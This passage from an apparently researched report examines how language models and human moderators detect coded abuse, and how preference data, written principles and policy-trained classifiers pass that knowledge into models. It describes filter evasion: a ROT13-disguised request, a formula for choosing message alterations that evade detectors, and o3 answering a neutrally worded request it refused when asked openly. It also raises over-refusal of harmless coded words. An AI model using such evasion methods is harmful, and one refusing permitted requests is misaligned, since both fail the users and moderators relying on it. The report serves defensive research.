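The size of the gap is less certain. Mehta and Giunchiglia scored the models' answers against meanings that children had validated, and judged the children's answers partly by how well they matched children's usage. 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don't Understand 'Let Him Cook'* reports that Mehta, who was about to start ninth grade, recruited 24 friends to help create the set of phrases. If these were the same 24 children who took the test, their 92% score partly measures their agreement with themselves. The paper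 describes stratified sampling, which is hard to reconcile with recruiting friends. Children from another country, or who played other games, might have scored much lower.

The groups also did somewhat different tasks. Children saw screenshots from the platforms and explained expressions in their own words, while adults filled in an online questionnaire. The moderators' test cases were mostly borderline posts, which may have made their task harder. Question format can change scores considerably. In *Far Out* (2026), a test of Australian and Indian English slang, models averaged up to 0.8 accuracy when they chose from a list of answers, but did much worse when they had to produce the slang themselves.

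The researchers gave the models each expression without any surrounding conversation and asked them to list any safety concerns or harmful interpretations. This tests whether a model can list a sarcastic use of "let him cook", but not whether it would detect one in a chat between players.

None of this explains why the adults did so badly. Circular gold labels could inflate the children's scores, but they would not affect whether a moderator knew what a phrase meant. Some moderators may have understood the slang but disagreed with the children about what counts as a risk. However, moderators also got the basic meaning wrong more than a quarter of the time, and the children are the natural authority on what the slang means.

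Moderators do much better when the task suits their training. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared how well professional reviewers and models that can process images and video identified content that advertisers might want to avoid, such as drugs, alcohol, or scenes of death and injury. The reviewers outscored every model in every category. A reviewer can apply a rule about alcohol to a video of someone drinking without belonging to any particular community. The two studies differ in too many other ways to compare directly, but together they suggest that skill at applying a policy is largely separate from knowledge of a code.

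People can recognise some coded language without insider knowledge of the community that uses it. Agarwal and Falade (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, studied toxic coded language in Reddit discussions of climate change. They concluded that general readers could recognise euphemistic labels, but only experts could spot some misuses of scientific jargon. A climate scientist would be a better source of gold labels for posts with those misuses than a moderator or a forum member.

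### Learning a forum's language from examples

Models can acquire some of this knowledge from a community's writing. In *IYKYK*, De Kock, Riabi and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from two extremist forums, the misogynistic Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. (The paper is unrelated to the similarly titled study of reclaimed slurs by Chance and colleagues.) The researchers tested eight models, most of them released in 2024, on six tasks.

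Doctoral researchers in sociology who specialise in these groups' rhetoric provided the gold labels. They were outsiders who had learned the language by studying it, like the annotator in the Tigray study who recognised the cockroach insult after archiving harmful posts. A single expert labelled each forum's full word list, so no one else checked the labels for mistakes or personal preferences.

In the first task, models had to decide whether a word belonged to a forum's in-group language. De Kock and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged words that really are in-group language, and recall is the share of in-group words that the model flagged. F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a model needs both to be high to get a high score. If 10% of words were in-group language and a model flagged every word, its recall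 would be 1 and its precision 0.1, giving an F1 of only 0.18.

The best model, Llama 3.3, scored 0.80 for Incels and 0.644 for Stormfront when its instructions named the forum and its ideology and gave examples of what to include. These scores were about 0.10 higher than with less detailed instructions. The Incels score was higher partly because the forum's users attach a few favourite word parts to many others, so a model can spot a new compound without knowing what it means. When the researchers excluded words with the most common parts, the best score for Incels fell to 0.71.

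Asking Llama 3.3 to define terms produced the most encouraging results. With only the word and a general description of in-group language, it correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms. With full instructions and ten posts containing the word, it correctly defined 90.3%. For Stormfront, it correctly defined 73.5% of the terms with ten posts, hardly more than with one. De Kock and colleagues suggest this is because Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols. Ten posts may show what kind of person uses an acronym without revealing what the letters stand for.

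This supports Collins's view that people learn a community's language through exposure to it, and suggests that fairly little exposure can sometimes be enough. But the researchers had already done the hardest part by giving the model a confirmed code word, telling it where the word came from and retrieving posts containing it. A moderator who reads "cosmopolitan" in a queue gets none of this help. The examples can also mislead. For one transphobic term that is also an ordinary word, all ten sample posts happened to use the literal meaning.

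*Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* reports a similar benefit from context in a friendlier setting. The 2026 study asked a small set of models to define queer slang from 1,024 sentences written by internet users. The models did better when they were given the whole sentence and told that the subject was queer slang. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, context eliminated completely wrong definitions, although some definitions still missed cultural nuances. The models still performed below the human upper bound.

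De Kock and colleagues also tried domain adaptation, which means continuing to train a model on text from the setting where it will be used. They trained an older type of language model on about nine million posts from each forum, then trained it to judge how urgently a post needed intervention. Adaptation on Incels posts raised its F1 on English posts from 0.646 to 0.681. On a second task, rating how radical a post was, adaptation on posts from both forums raised F1 from 0.564 to 0.600. The posts in these tests mostly expressed jihadist or far-right views, so training on posts from one kind of extremist helped the model assess posts from another.

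These gains are modest for such a large amount of text. Developers often remove toxic text before pretraining so that models will not reproduce it, but de Kock and colleagues warn that this can make models worse at recognising it. They suggest separate models for writing and monitoring. That would suit a platform's filter, but a chatbot has to both understand a user's coded request and write the reply.

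### How much a written taxonomy helps

Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested giving a model a general explanation of how people hide meanings, instead of example posts that convey a code without explaining it. Their taxonomy describes 11 ways of encoding a meaning, divided into 33 subtypes. Some are as simple as changing letters or writing a word backwards, while others give an ordinary word or sign a new meaning.

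Two annotators labelled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky and found coded language in 44.8% of them. The researchers then asked three models to find the coded posts. Each model did this without a taxonomy, with each of four existing ones, and with the researchers' own. The rest of the prompt, including four worked examples, stayed the same. The researchers repeated the test on 800 Chinese Google Maps reviews that another team had collected and labelled.

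The table shows the models' macro-F1 scores for identifying coded posts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for coded posts and the F1 for uncoded ones. Zhang and colleagues developed the "2014 taxonomy" from the nicknames Chinese internet users invent for people and other entities.

| Model | English: no taxonomy | English: 2014 taxonomy | English: new taxonomy | Chinese: no taxonomy | Chinese: 2014 taxonomy | Chinese: new taxonomy |
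|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.771 | 0.752 | 0.839 | 0.496 | 0.585 | 0.672 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.816 | 0.776 | 0.830 | 0.708 | 0.721 | 0.807 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.790 | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.443 | 0.552 | 0.567 |

The new taxonomy improved every model in both languages, so some knowledge of coded language can evidently be written into a few pages of instructions. The gain ranged from 0.068 for GPT-5.4 in English to 0.014 for Sonnet 4.6, which was already the best model without the taxonomy. Sonnet 4.6's training may have already covered some of the taxonomy's content.

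The 2014 taxonomy made all three models worse in English but better in Chinese. Firoozfar and colleagues argue that a taxonomy helps only if it covers enough of the ways people encode meaning. A model given a partial list may treat it as complete and miss anything that does not fit. Meta's reviewers may have made a similar mistake with the Polish curtains post, when their guidelines covered how to treat a flag but not a joke about suicide that used one.

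The new taxonomy raised GPT-5.4's recall from 59% to 95% on posts containing ciphers and other formal systems, but only from 56% to 71% on posts that gave existing words or signs a new meaning. This difference would be expected if rules are easier to write down than associations. Once a model has read that people sometimes write words backwards, it can decode any such word. A warning that people sometimes give innocent words a second meaning is less useful, because it doesn't list the words or their second meanings. These figures may overstate the new taxonomy's benefit, because the researchers used its definitions to sort the posts into categories.

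When GPT-5.4 had to mark the exact words that were coded, the taxonomy helped it find more of them but also led it to mark more words wrongly. Recall rose from 0.483 to 0.623, while precision fell from 0.791 to 0.707. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend using the taxonomy for early screening, not automatic enforcement. They also stress that knowing how someone has hidden a meaning does not reveal whether it is harmful. A teenager avoiding a filter to discuss self-harm might write the same altered word as someone encouraging self-harm.

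Written definitions helped less when the difficulty was judging a familiar word. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested nine systems on the 300 texts that Chance and colleagues had collected, which contain partly reclaimed slurs. The systems included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and specialised moderation systems such as LlamaGuard 3, so the models were old by the time the study appeared in November 2026. One version of the prompt described only the task, and the other added definitions and explanations of reclaimed and derogatory uses.

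The definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than they changed the decisions. A model may therefore explain a decision in the vocabulary of a new guideline without following the guideline, and a developer who checked only the explanations could miss this. Some systems could not use the definitions because their policy was not part of the prompt. None of the systems reliably agreed with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed.

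The annotators often disagreed, so no system could have matched all of them, and Chance and Chang had to combine their answers into one label for each text. It would be more informative to know whether a system disagreed with the annotators more than they disagreed with each other.

### Finding rare codes among ordinary posts

Codes are much rarer on most platforms than in these tests. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) studied Chinese reviews on Google Maps, the source of the Chinese data that Firoozfar and colleagues used. Some reviewers hide complaints in phrases that seem meaningless or positive. For example, the characters for "newspaper" and "eat" sound like a hurried version of "not tasty". The reviews are of businesses in the United States, and Chinese speakers can often work out the warning when the owner and translation software cannot.

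The dataset contains 7,744 reviews, of which 900 are coded. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest F1 for finding the coded reviews, at 0.78, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.77 and GPT-5-mini at 0.74. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.56 and 0.46. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

The score of 0.78 comes from a dataset in which nearly 12% of the reviews are coded. When Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews without first searching for codes, they found only 19 coded ones, or 0.35%. If DeepSeek-V3.2 made mistakes at the same rates on 100,000 such reviews, it would find about 277 of the 350 coded ones and wrongly flag about 3,100 others, so only about one flagged review in 12 would be coded. The actual result might be somewhat better, since the researchers collected some of the dataset's uncoded reviews because they looked suspicious. Any platform where coded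 abuse is rare would have the same problem with false flags.

The dataset may also make recall look better than it is. Wan and colleagues began with a dictionary of known codes, searched for reviews that contained them, added any new codes they noticed and searched again. Every search could miss a completely unfamiliar code, and the recall score would then not count a model's failure to detect it. The reviews end in 2022, so the models' training data could also have included discussions of some of these codes.

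Of the 184 distinct coded expressions, 111 appeared only once. A glossary could cover the common ones, but a moderator would need to work out most of the others from their sound or context. Wan and colleagues also asked models to predict a review's star rating, first with the codes in place and then with their plain meanings substituted. The substitution made GPT-5-mini's predictions more accurate but left DeepSeek-V3.2's about the same.

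Finding dogwhistles that nobody has listed yet is harder still. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) built a test for this in *Making FETCH! Happen*. They gave each system some known dogwhistles and a large collection of posts, and asked it to find other dogwhistles. Their own method, EarShot, retrieved posts similar to those containing the known examples. In one version, a language model then listed any dogwhistles it found in these posts.

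On a collection of seven million tweets, this version with Llama 3.1 8B found 60% of the remaining dogwhistles, but less than 1% of its suggestions were correct. A more cautious version got 10% of its suggestions right but found only 1.5% of the dogwhistles. Sasse and colleagues used small models that are now well out of date, so newer ones could do much better, but their analysis of the mistakes is probably more durable. The systems tended to find older, well-known dogwhistles and had trouble with recent ones, emoji and phrases with many innocent uses.

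Sasse and colleagues scored answers on the tweets against the glossary that Mendelsohn and colleagues published in 2023, so a system would unavoidably lose marks for discovering a real dogwhistle missing from the glossary. The glossary may also be in the training data of models trained after 2023, so a model's ability to repeat its entries is now weak evidence that it could recognise a dogwhistle nobody had explained to it.

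### Avoiding detection without losing readers

Fillies and colleagues also describe the trade-off between evading software and remaining readable mathematically. Let d be the amount of alteration in a message, U(d) the share of readers who still understand it, and D(d) the probability that a detector flags it. A writer who wants to reach as many people as possible without being detected would choose the d that maximises U(d) × (1 − D(d)).

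For example, suppose that with light alteration 90% of readers understand a message and the detector catches it 80% of the time. The product is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If with heavier alteration 60% understand it and the detector catches it 20% of the time, the product rises to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. With still heavier alteration that only 10% can follow, the product cannot exceed 0.1 even if the detector never catches the message, so the writer does best somewhere in the middle.

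Fillies and colleagues expect readers' understanding of a message to fall along an S-shaped curve as the message is altered more, U(d) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))), where d is the amount of alteration. β is the amount at which half the readers understand the message, and α determines how sharply understanding falls around that point. Readers with more shared background have a higher β, so abuse within a close community can be harder to detect than abuse aimed at the general public.

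The researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each in seven ways, with five levels of each alteration. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on the resulting 700 messages. Code words hid the misinformation best. With about two code words in a sentence of 10 to 15 words, GPT-4o missed the misinformation half the time. Altered spellings worked badly. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the sentences in which half the words had unusual spellings, probably because substitutions such as "3" for "e" are common online.

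The models could sometimes flag a message they could not decode. When a sentence contained one code word, GPT-4o-mini recovered the original word in only 40% of cases, yet it flagged most sentences until they contained about three code words. Fillies and colleagues suggest that a model can detect an odd pattern without recovering the meaning. This may be enough for a filter that sends posts to a human reviewer, but not for a chatbot that has to answer the user.

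The experiment had no human participants, and models served as both the readers and the detector. Detection and decoding both tended to decline as alterations increased, but the results do not show at what point human readers would stop understanding the messages. An insider might easily understand a message that GPT-4o could not decode. The experiment also covered only misinformation, which a model can check against what it has learned about COVID-19. A sentence containing a dogwhistle may include no false claim to check.

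### Codes that appear after training

A test of known codes cannot show whether a model worked out a meaning or remembered an explanation from its training data. To tell the difference, researchers need words that first appeared after the model's cutoff, the date when its training data end. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) estimated when each of 4,271 new Korean words first appeared and tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's cutoff. Most of the words are unrelated to abuse, but the results are the best available evidence on how models handle vocabulary they have not seen.

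Kim and colleagues first gave only the word and asked for a definition, then added one sentence that used it. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct definitions for some of the models.

| Model and cutoff | Older words, alone | Newer words, alone | Older words, in a sentence | Newer words, in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, October 2023 | 22.1 | 7.1 | 45.2 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5, September 2024 | 51.2 | 21.2 | 70.9 | 49.4 |
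| Gemini 3 Flash, January 2025 | 64.9 | 25.8 | 71.9 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, January 2026 | 40.8 | 11.2 | 62.2 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol, February 2026 | 57.5 | 19.5 | 70.0 | 41.5 |

Every model in the table did much worse on newer words. GPT-5.6 sol defined more than half of the older words from memory but fewer than a fifth of the newer ones. Someone who tested it only on older words would greatly overestimate how well it would handle newly coined ones. The models may have defined some newer words correctly because the parts of the word revealed its meaning, or because the word was older than the researchers thought. Each model had a different set of newer words, so the figures are better for comparing a single model's results on older and newer words than for ranking the models.

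Across the 13 proprietary models, one sentence of context raised the share of newer words defined correctly from 11.1% to 31.2%. The models scored 83.3% when they only had to choose the right word for a gap in a sentence. A developer who relied on multiple-choice questions could therefore conclude that a model understood newer words that it usually could not define.

This benefit may not extend to the hardest kind of coded harm. Kim and colleagues included only new word forms, not existing words that had acquired new meanings. They also checked that each sample sentence used the word in the intended sense. People who use dogwhistles often choose sentences in which the innocent meaning also makes sense, and little about a familiar word prompts a moderator or a model to look for clues to another meaning.

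Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, examined English words, such as "snowflake", that have gained a hateful meaning while keeping an innocent one. They cite Florio and colleagues (2020), who found that hate speech classifiers lost more than 10 to 15% of their F1 on posts written long after their training data. Those classifiers were much simpler than current language models, so the size of the loss may differ, but language models are also tied to the period they learned from. When Franzese and colleagues had a model sort the words' definitions, they hid the words themselves, because models tend to assume that a word people now use only as an insult was always one.

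None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026, which may be considerably better at inferring a hidden meaning from context. Testing them on codes from an old glossary would not show whether they are. Researchers would need codes that appeared after each model's cutoff, shown in whole conversations and mixed with innocent uses of the same words. They would also need one group of insiders to supply the gold labels and another to take the test alongside moderators who saw the same material.

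## How preference data and written principles carry a judgement into a model

A model that can accurately explain what a code means may still write the harmful caption a user asks for. Whether it does depends largely on its training after pretraining. Developers can train it on people's choices between answers, on written principles, or on both. A moderator's knowledge of a code can get lost in any of these approaches, though in different ways.

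### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Preference training first appealed to researchers because people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot specify. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, without anyone having to write a formula for a good backflip. For more standard tasks, contractors read a description of one or two sentences, then compared pairs of video clips, each lasting a second or two. They spent three to five seconds on an average pair.

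This seems well suited to moderators' tacit knowledge, because a moderator who cannot explain why a request sounds sinister can still choose the better of two replies to it. But the contractors could see everything the robot did, whereas a coded request looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the code.

For a language model, raters follow written instructions to choose between answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores that predict their choices. Developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

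P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 1 for answer A predicts that raters will choose it 73% of the time, and a lead of 2.2 predicts 90%.

As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the comparisons, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on differences in reward. Because only the differences matter, adding 5 to every score would not change any predicted choice, and a high score is not an absolute measure of how safe an answer is.

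The last stage of training makes the model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. People never see most of these answers. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the software's interactions with its environment. The reward model has to extend the raters' choices to everything else, so it can spread a single well-informed judgement or a single mistake widely.

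### When one rater in ten knows the code

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A user asks for a fawn video caption that uses "accountability" to invite viewers to post their height and weight. In answer A, the model recognises the code, declines to write the caption and offers support. In answer B, it cheerfully complies. Raters who know the code choose A 90% of the time, while other raters choose it only 20% of the time because the suspicion seems baseless to them.

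If a share q of raters know the code, the probability that A wins a comparison is 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q. This exceeds 50% only when q is above 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%. Below that share, training favours the answer that helps with the harm.

The size of the preference also affects the scores. If a share p of the votes goes to A, the reward model fits the votes best when σ(r_A − r_B) = p, so the gap between the scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). The table shows what happens as more raters know the code. The last two columns assume that the developer uses every vote separately.

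| Raters who know the code | A wins a single vote | A wins a three-rater majority | Two raters agree | Best-fitting gap, r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 10% | 68% | −1.4 |
| 10% | 27% | 18% | 61% | −1.0 |
| 43% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 62% | 68% | 53% | +0.5 |
| 100% | 90% | 97% | 82% | +2.2 |

Majority voting can discard correct judgements when few raters know a code. If one rater in ten knows it, A, the correct choice, wins 27% of single votes but only about 18% of three-rater majorities (3 × 0.27² × 0.73 + 0.27³), a drop of a third. Majority voting is usually a sensible way to remove careless mistakes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

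Agreement between raters is also a poor guide to data quality. Two raters agree 68% of the time when neither knows the code, but only 61% of the time when one rater in ten knows it. A developer who relied on agreement would think the data had got worse just as a few raters began to recognise the abuse.

A standard allowance for human error would not correct for raters who miss coded abuse. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This makes the predicted choices less extreme, but it still favours whichever answer most raters chose. Raters who miss a code consistently prefer the friendlier answer, so their errors are not random.

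In practice, 43% would not be an exact threshold. A reward model learns from many prompts, so it might treat a coded request for eating disorder content as raters treated open ones, if it had learned in pretraining that the two mean the same thing. It might also apply to the coded request a preference for cheerful compliance that it learned from raters' choices on thousands of harmless caption requests. No laboratory has published how many of its raters recognise a given code, or how they vote when they do.

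A mistake can also affect the next round of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the trained model can change which comparisons raters see later. If training favours B, the model will write fewer answers like A. Later raters who know the code may then have to choose between two cheerful captions, a choice that reveals nothing about what they know.

### Sending coded prompts to people who know the code

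A developer could keep raters who know the code from being outvoted by sending them the coded prompts. If every such comparison went to them, A would win 90% of the time, but sending them only some might be enough. If a share f goes to them and the rest goes to the general pool, where one rater in ten knows the code, A wins with probability 0.27 + 0.63f, which passes 50% when f is about 37%.

This calculation assumes that the reward model treats all the coded prompts alike. If the developer can identify only well-known codes, the reward model may learn to favour A for those and B for the newer ones.

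A person or a program also has to flag a prompt before a specialist sees it. Automatic methods for choosing what people label tend to select examples on which models are uncertain. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent people the pairs on which the models disagreed most, although this made results worse on some tasks. OpenAI's documentation for developers who use its moderation model lists expert annotation and active learning among its sources of training data. Active learning usually means having people label the examples that are hardest for a model to classify. If a model confidently classifies a coded prompt as harmless, neither method is likely to select it. Searching for expressions that moderators have recently reported would be a better way to find such prompts, and informed raters could also check a random sample.

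Better routing creates a new problem if the informed raters see only harmful uses of "accountability". The reward model can then fit nearly all their choices by scoring wary answers higher whenever the word appears. The finished chatbot might lecture someone who only wants an accountability partner for running.

To prevent this, the developer has to add harmless prompts that contain the same word. Suppose there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and informed raters choose the wary answer 90% of the time for the harmful ones and 10% for the harmless ones. A reward model that relied on the word alone would do best by predicting a 50% chance of the wary answer every time, with an average loss of 0.69 per comparison. It could reduce the loss to about 0.33 by learning to use the rest of the conversation. The more closely the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones, the more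 the reward model has to learn from the context. Insiders would be useful in writing both kinds.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) took a similar precaution in OpenAI's research on safety training in general, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Their 6,700 training conversations included ordinary requests and borderline ones that the model should answer, such as requests to classify harmful text. They did not test pairs of harmful and harmless uses of the same code.

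### Who rates and what instructions they get

Early preference studies gave raters both instructions and examples. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers sent the data-labelling company Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. Examples can convey things that instructions leave out, as Polanyi argued, but raters who understood the task similarly still disagreed significantly. The paper also warns against using the same group to train and evaluate a model, because the model may have learned that group's quirks. The same problem would arise if nobody in the group knew a particular code.

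OpenAI gave a fuller account of its raters in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Because prompts could involve controversial or sensitive topics, the researchers screened candidates with a test. They trained those who passed, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Such a chat room could spread knowledge of a code much as a moderation team's calibration session can, as long as a rater noticed something odd and asked about it.

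These raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that had produced none of the training data agreed 77.3%. Researchers are not much more consistent. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers comparing summaries agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Neither paper reports a separate figure for coded requests.

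Instructions can also require raters to set aside what they know. During training, the InstructGPT researchers prioritised helpfulness over avoiding harm when the two conflicted. A rater who recognised a coded request might have had to choose the answer that complied with it, much as Meta's reviewers may have recognised the Serbs in the Knin cartoon and still left it up. Prioritising helpfulness was a deliberate choice for one early model, and OpenAI's later methods give safety much more weight.

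Supervision can cause a similar loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) discusses "researcher-labeler disagreement", where paid raters' choices do not match what the researchers intended. One team tried to reduce it with detailed training, an open channel for questions and regular feedback, and reached 77% agreement. This approach makes sense when the researchers know the right answer, but if a rater recognises a dogwhistle that the researchers have never heard of, the same feedback could teach the rater to ignore it.

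The best-documented example of missing knowledge in safety ratings comes from Mu and colleagues, who found that some raters judging answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. They attribute such problems to vague instructions, which leave raters to rely on their own biases. An extra sentence in the instructions would have prevented this one, but fixing such a problem afterwards often means relabelling old data or collecting more. If raters failed to recognise coded abuse, the mistake would probably be harder to find, because a developer who didn't know the code would see nothing wrong with their choices.

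### Clinicians as expert raters

OpenAI's work on mental health is a well-documented example of a laboratory using specialists. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed over a few months, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts, and others rated the safety of answers, analysed them or advised on the general approach. OpenAI also asked outside experts to review its taxonomies, the detailed guides that describe sensitive conversations and distinguish good answers from bad ones.

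Knowledge that a clinician can't put into a taxonomy might still influence the model through a rating or an ideal answer. OpenAI does not report how many of the ratings became preference data, so it isn't clear how much of the clinicians' judgement entered the model through them.

Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers from different models and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. This is good evidence that the newer model handled these conversations better. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the clinicians' work.

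The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of judgements about whether an answer was desirable, which is close to the agreement among InstructGPT's ordinary raters, although the tasks were different. Expertise evidently doesn't remove disagreement about how to respond to someone in distress, and there is no obvious reason it would for coded abuse.

A laboratory could give moderators and insiders the same roles, but they would be harder to select than clinicians. Clinicians have a professional qualification, but no similar qualification shows that someone knows the current slang of a pro-eating-disorder forum. Working as a moderator is weak evidence of that knowledge, since the moderators Mehta and Giunchiglia tested were hardly better than parents at spotting risks in children's slang. Someone who knows a code also may not be good at answering a vulnerable person, so an insider could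 explain what the user means and a clinician could then write the ideal answer.

As part of the same work, OpenAI changed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to say they should pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide or self-harm. In a later post on recognising context, OpenAI wrote that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across several messages or hidden in ordinary conversation. Algospeak such as "unalive" could be such a sign, but OpenAI published no separate results for it. The later work covered only self-harm and harm to others, which leaves out many dogwhistles and coded sexual solicitation.

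### Broad principles and detailed rules

Written principles can cover a code even if most raters don't know it. One informed author can be enough, if the model can apply what they write.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on broad principles and good judgement rather than strict rules, because rules "often fail to anticipate every situation". It keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would be especially serious or people might exploit flexibility. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to generate synthetic data and rank answers.

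A broad principle can cover a code invented after the principle was written. Under the constitution, Claude should consider how likely an action is to cause harm, given the plausible reasons behind a request. A model that knows the "accountability" code can apply this principle without a specific rule. Without that knowledge, it will see a wholesome request and conclude, correctly given what it knows, that the risk is low. Askell and colleagues similarly list limited knowledge of the world or the context as a cause of unsafe behaviour, separate from harmful values.

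The constitution may also help with harmless algospeak, since it says that Claude should never treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. This principle gives a model a reason to keep talking to someone who mentions "unaliving" themselves, and a reason not to refuse every request that contains a word it doesn't recognise.

The rule-based rewards that Mu and colleagues tested are much more specific. Researchers break the desired behaviour down into simple true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". A language model acting as a grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward for an answer c to a prompt p is

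R_total(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ w_i φ_i(p, c)

R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ_i is a feature of the answer, such as the probability that it is judgmental, and w_i is the weight on that feature. The researchers fit the weights to synthetic answers of known quality. They labelled only 518 answers by hand, which they used to refine the grader's prompts. They could change the desired behaviour by changing the rules.

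The method scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combined safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety ratings and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone. Clear rules can therefore teach a model a style of refusal more reliably than people's ratings can. The grader also has to be capable. Its average accuracy rose from 44% with the smallest model tested to 94% with the largest.

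But these rules describe how to answer a request after it has been classified. A hateful request calls for a refusal, and a harmless one for a complete and helpful answer. Mu and colleagues assume that the developer has a policy defining unsafe prompts and an automated moderation model to find them. If the moderation model classifies a coded request as harmless, the rules for harmless requests reward the model being trained for helping as fully as possible. Mu and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how the method works.

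### Teaching the model the text of a policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the safety policy itself. OpenAI first trains the model to be helpful, then adds the relevant policy text to the prompts and has the model reason about the policy before answering. Next, OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model on this reasoning and the answers, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it. In a final stage, a reward model with access to the policy scores further answers. People do not have to write or label any of the answers.

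OpenAI contrasts this with methods where developers use a policy only to produce labels, and the model must infer the policy from those labels. A model trained on the policy's text can connect a new case to the purpose of a rule. This could have helped with the Polish curtains post if the policy had explained why an attack on a symbol can also be an attack on people.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to avoid the police by taking untraceable payments for an adult website, and disguises the request with ROT13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The o1 model decodes the message, recalls the policy and refuses. It could decode the request because ROT13 follows a fixed rule, whereas no such rule connects "cosmopolitan" to its antisemitic meaning. The taxonomy that Firoozfar and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 likewise helped it more with ciphers than with familiar words.

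The method also requires developers to sort training prompts into safety categories so that the model is given the right part of the policy. If they put a coded solicitation in the wrong category, or treat it as an ordinary request, the model will not be trained to apply the relevant rule to it.

OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-5 partly because training a model to refuse had worked badly when users hid their intentions. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues show that the earlier o3 model refused an openly suspicious question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge but answered a more neutral one that asked for the same details. Their method puts more weight on what the answer contains. One reward model scores the answer's helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1, and another scores its safety, s, against the written policy for that category. The final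 reward is h × s, so a dangerous answer gets a low reward however helpful it is.

This should reduce the need to recognise some codes. If a user asks for a drug recipe in slang that the safety reward model doesn't recognise, a useful answer would still have to contain the recipe, which the reward model could detect. Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts, including some about hate speech. In their controlled comparison, it improved safety on requests whose purpose could be harmless or harmful, but they did not report separate results for coded language.

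The method is weaker when the abuse in an answer is coded. Suppose a user asks for a rousing speech against "the cosmopolitan elite", and a fluent speech would score 0.9 for helpfulness. If the safety reward model fails to detect the antisemitic meaning and scores the speech 1, the final reward is 0.9. An answer that points out the double meaning and offers a speech about inequality might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a final reward of 0.6. Training would then favour the antisemitic speech. If the safety reward model detected the meaning and scored the speech 0.1, its final reward would fall to 0.09. These scores are invented, but they show why a written policy against antisemitism may not be enough on its own.

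### Classifiers that read a policy

Developers can also give a written policy to a classifier that checks a chatbot's conversations or a platform's posts, so that it does not have to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples, as an ordinary classifier does. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends this approach for harms that are new or changing, and for those with too few examples to train an ordinary classifier.

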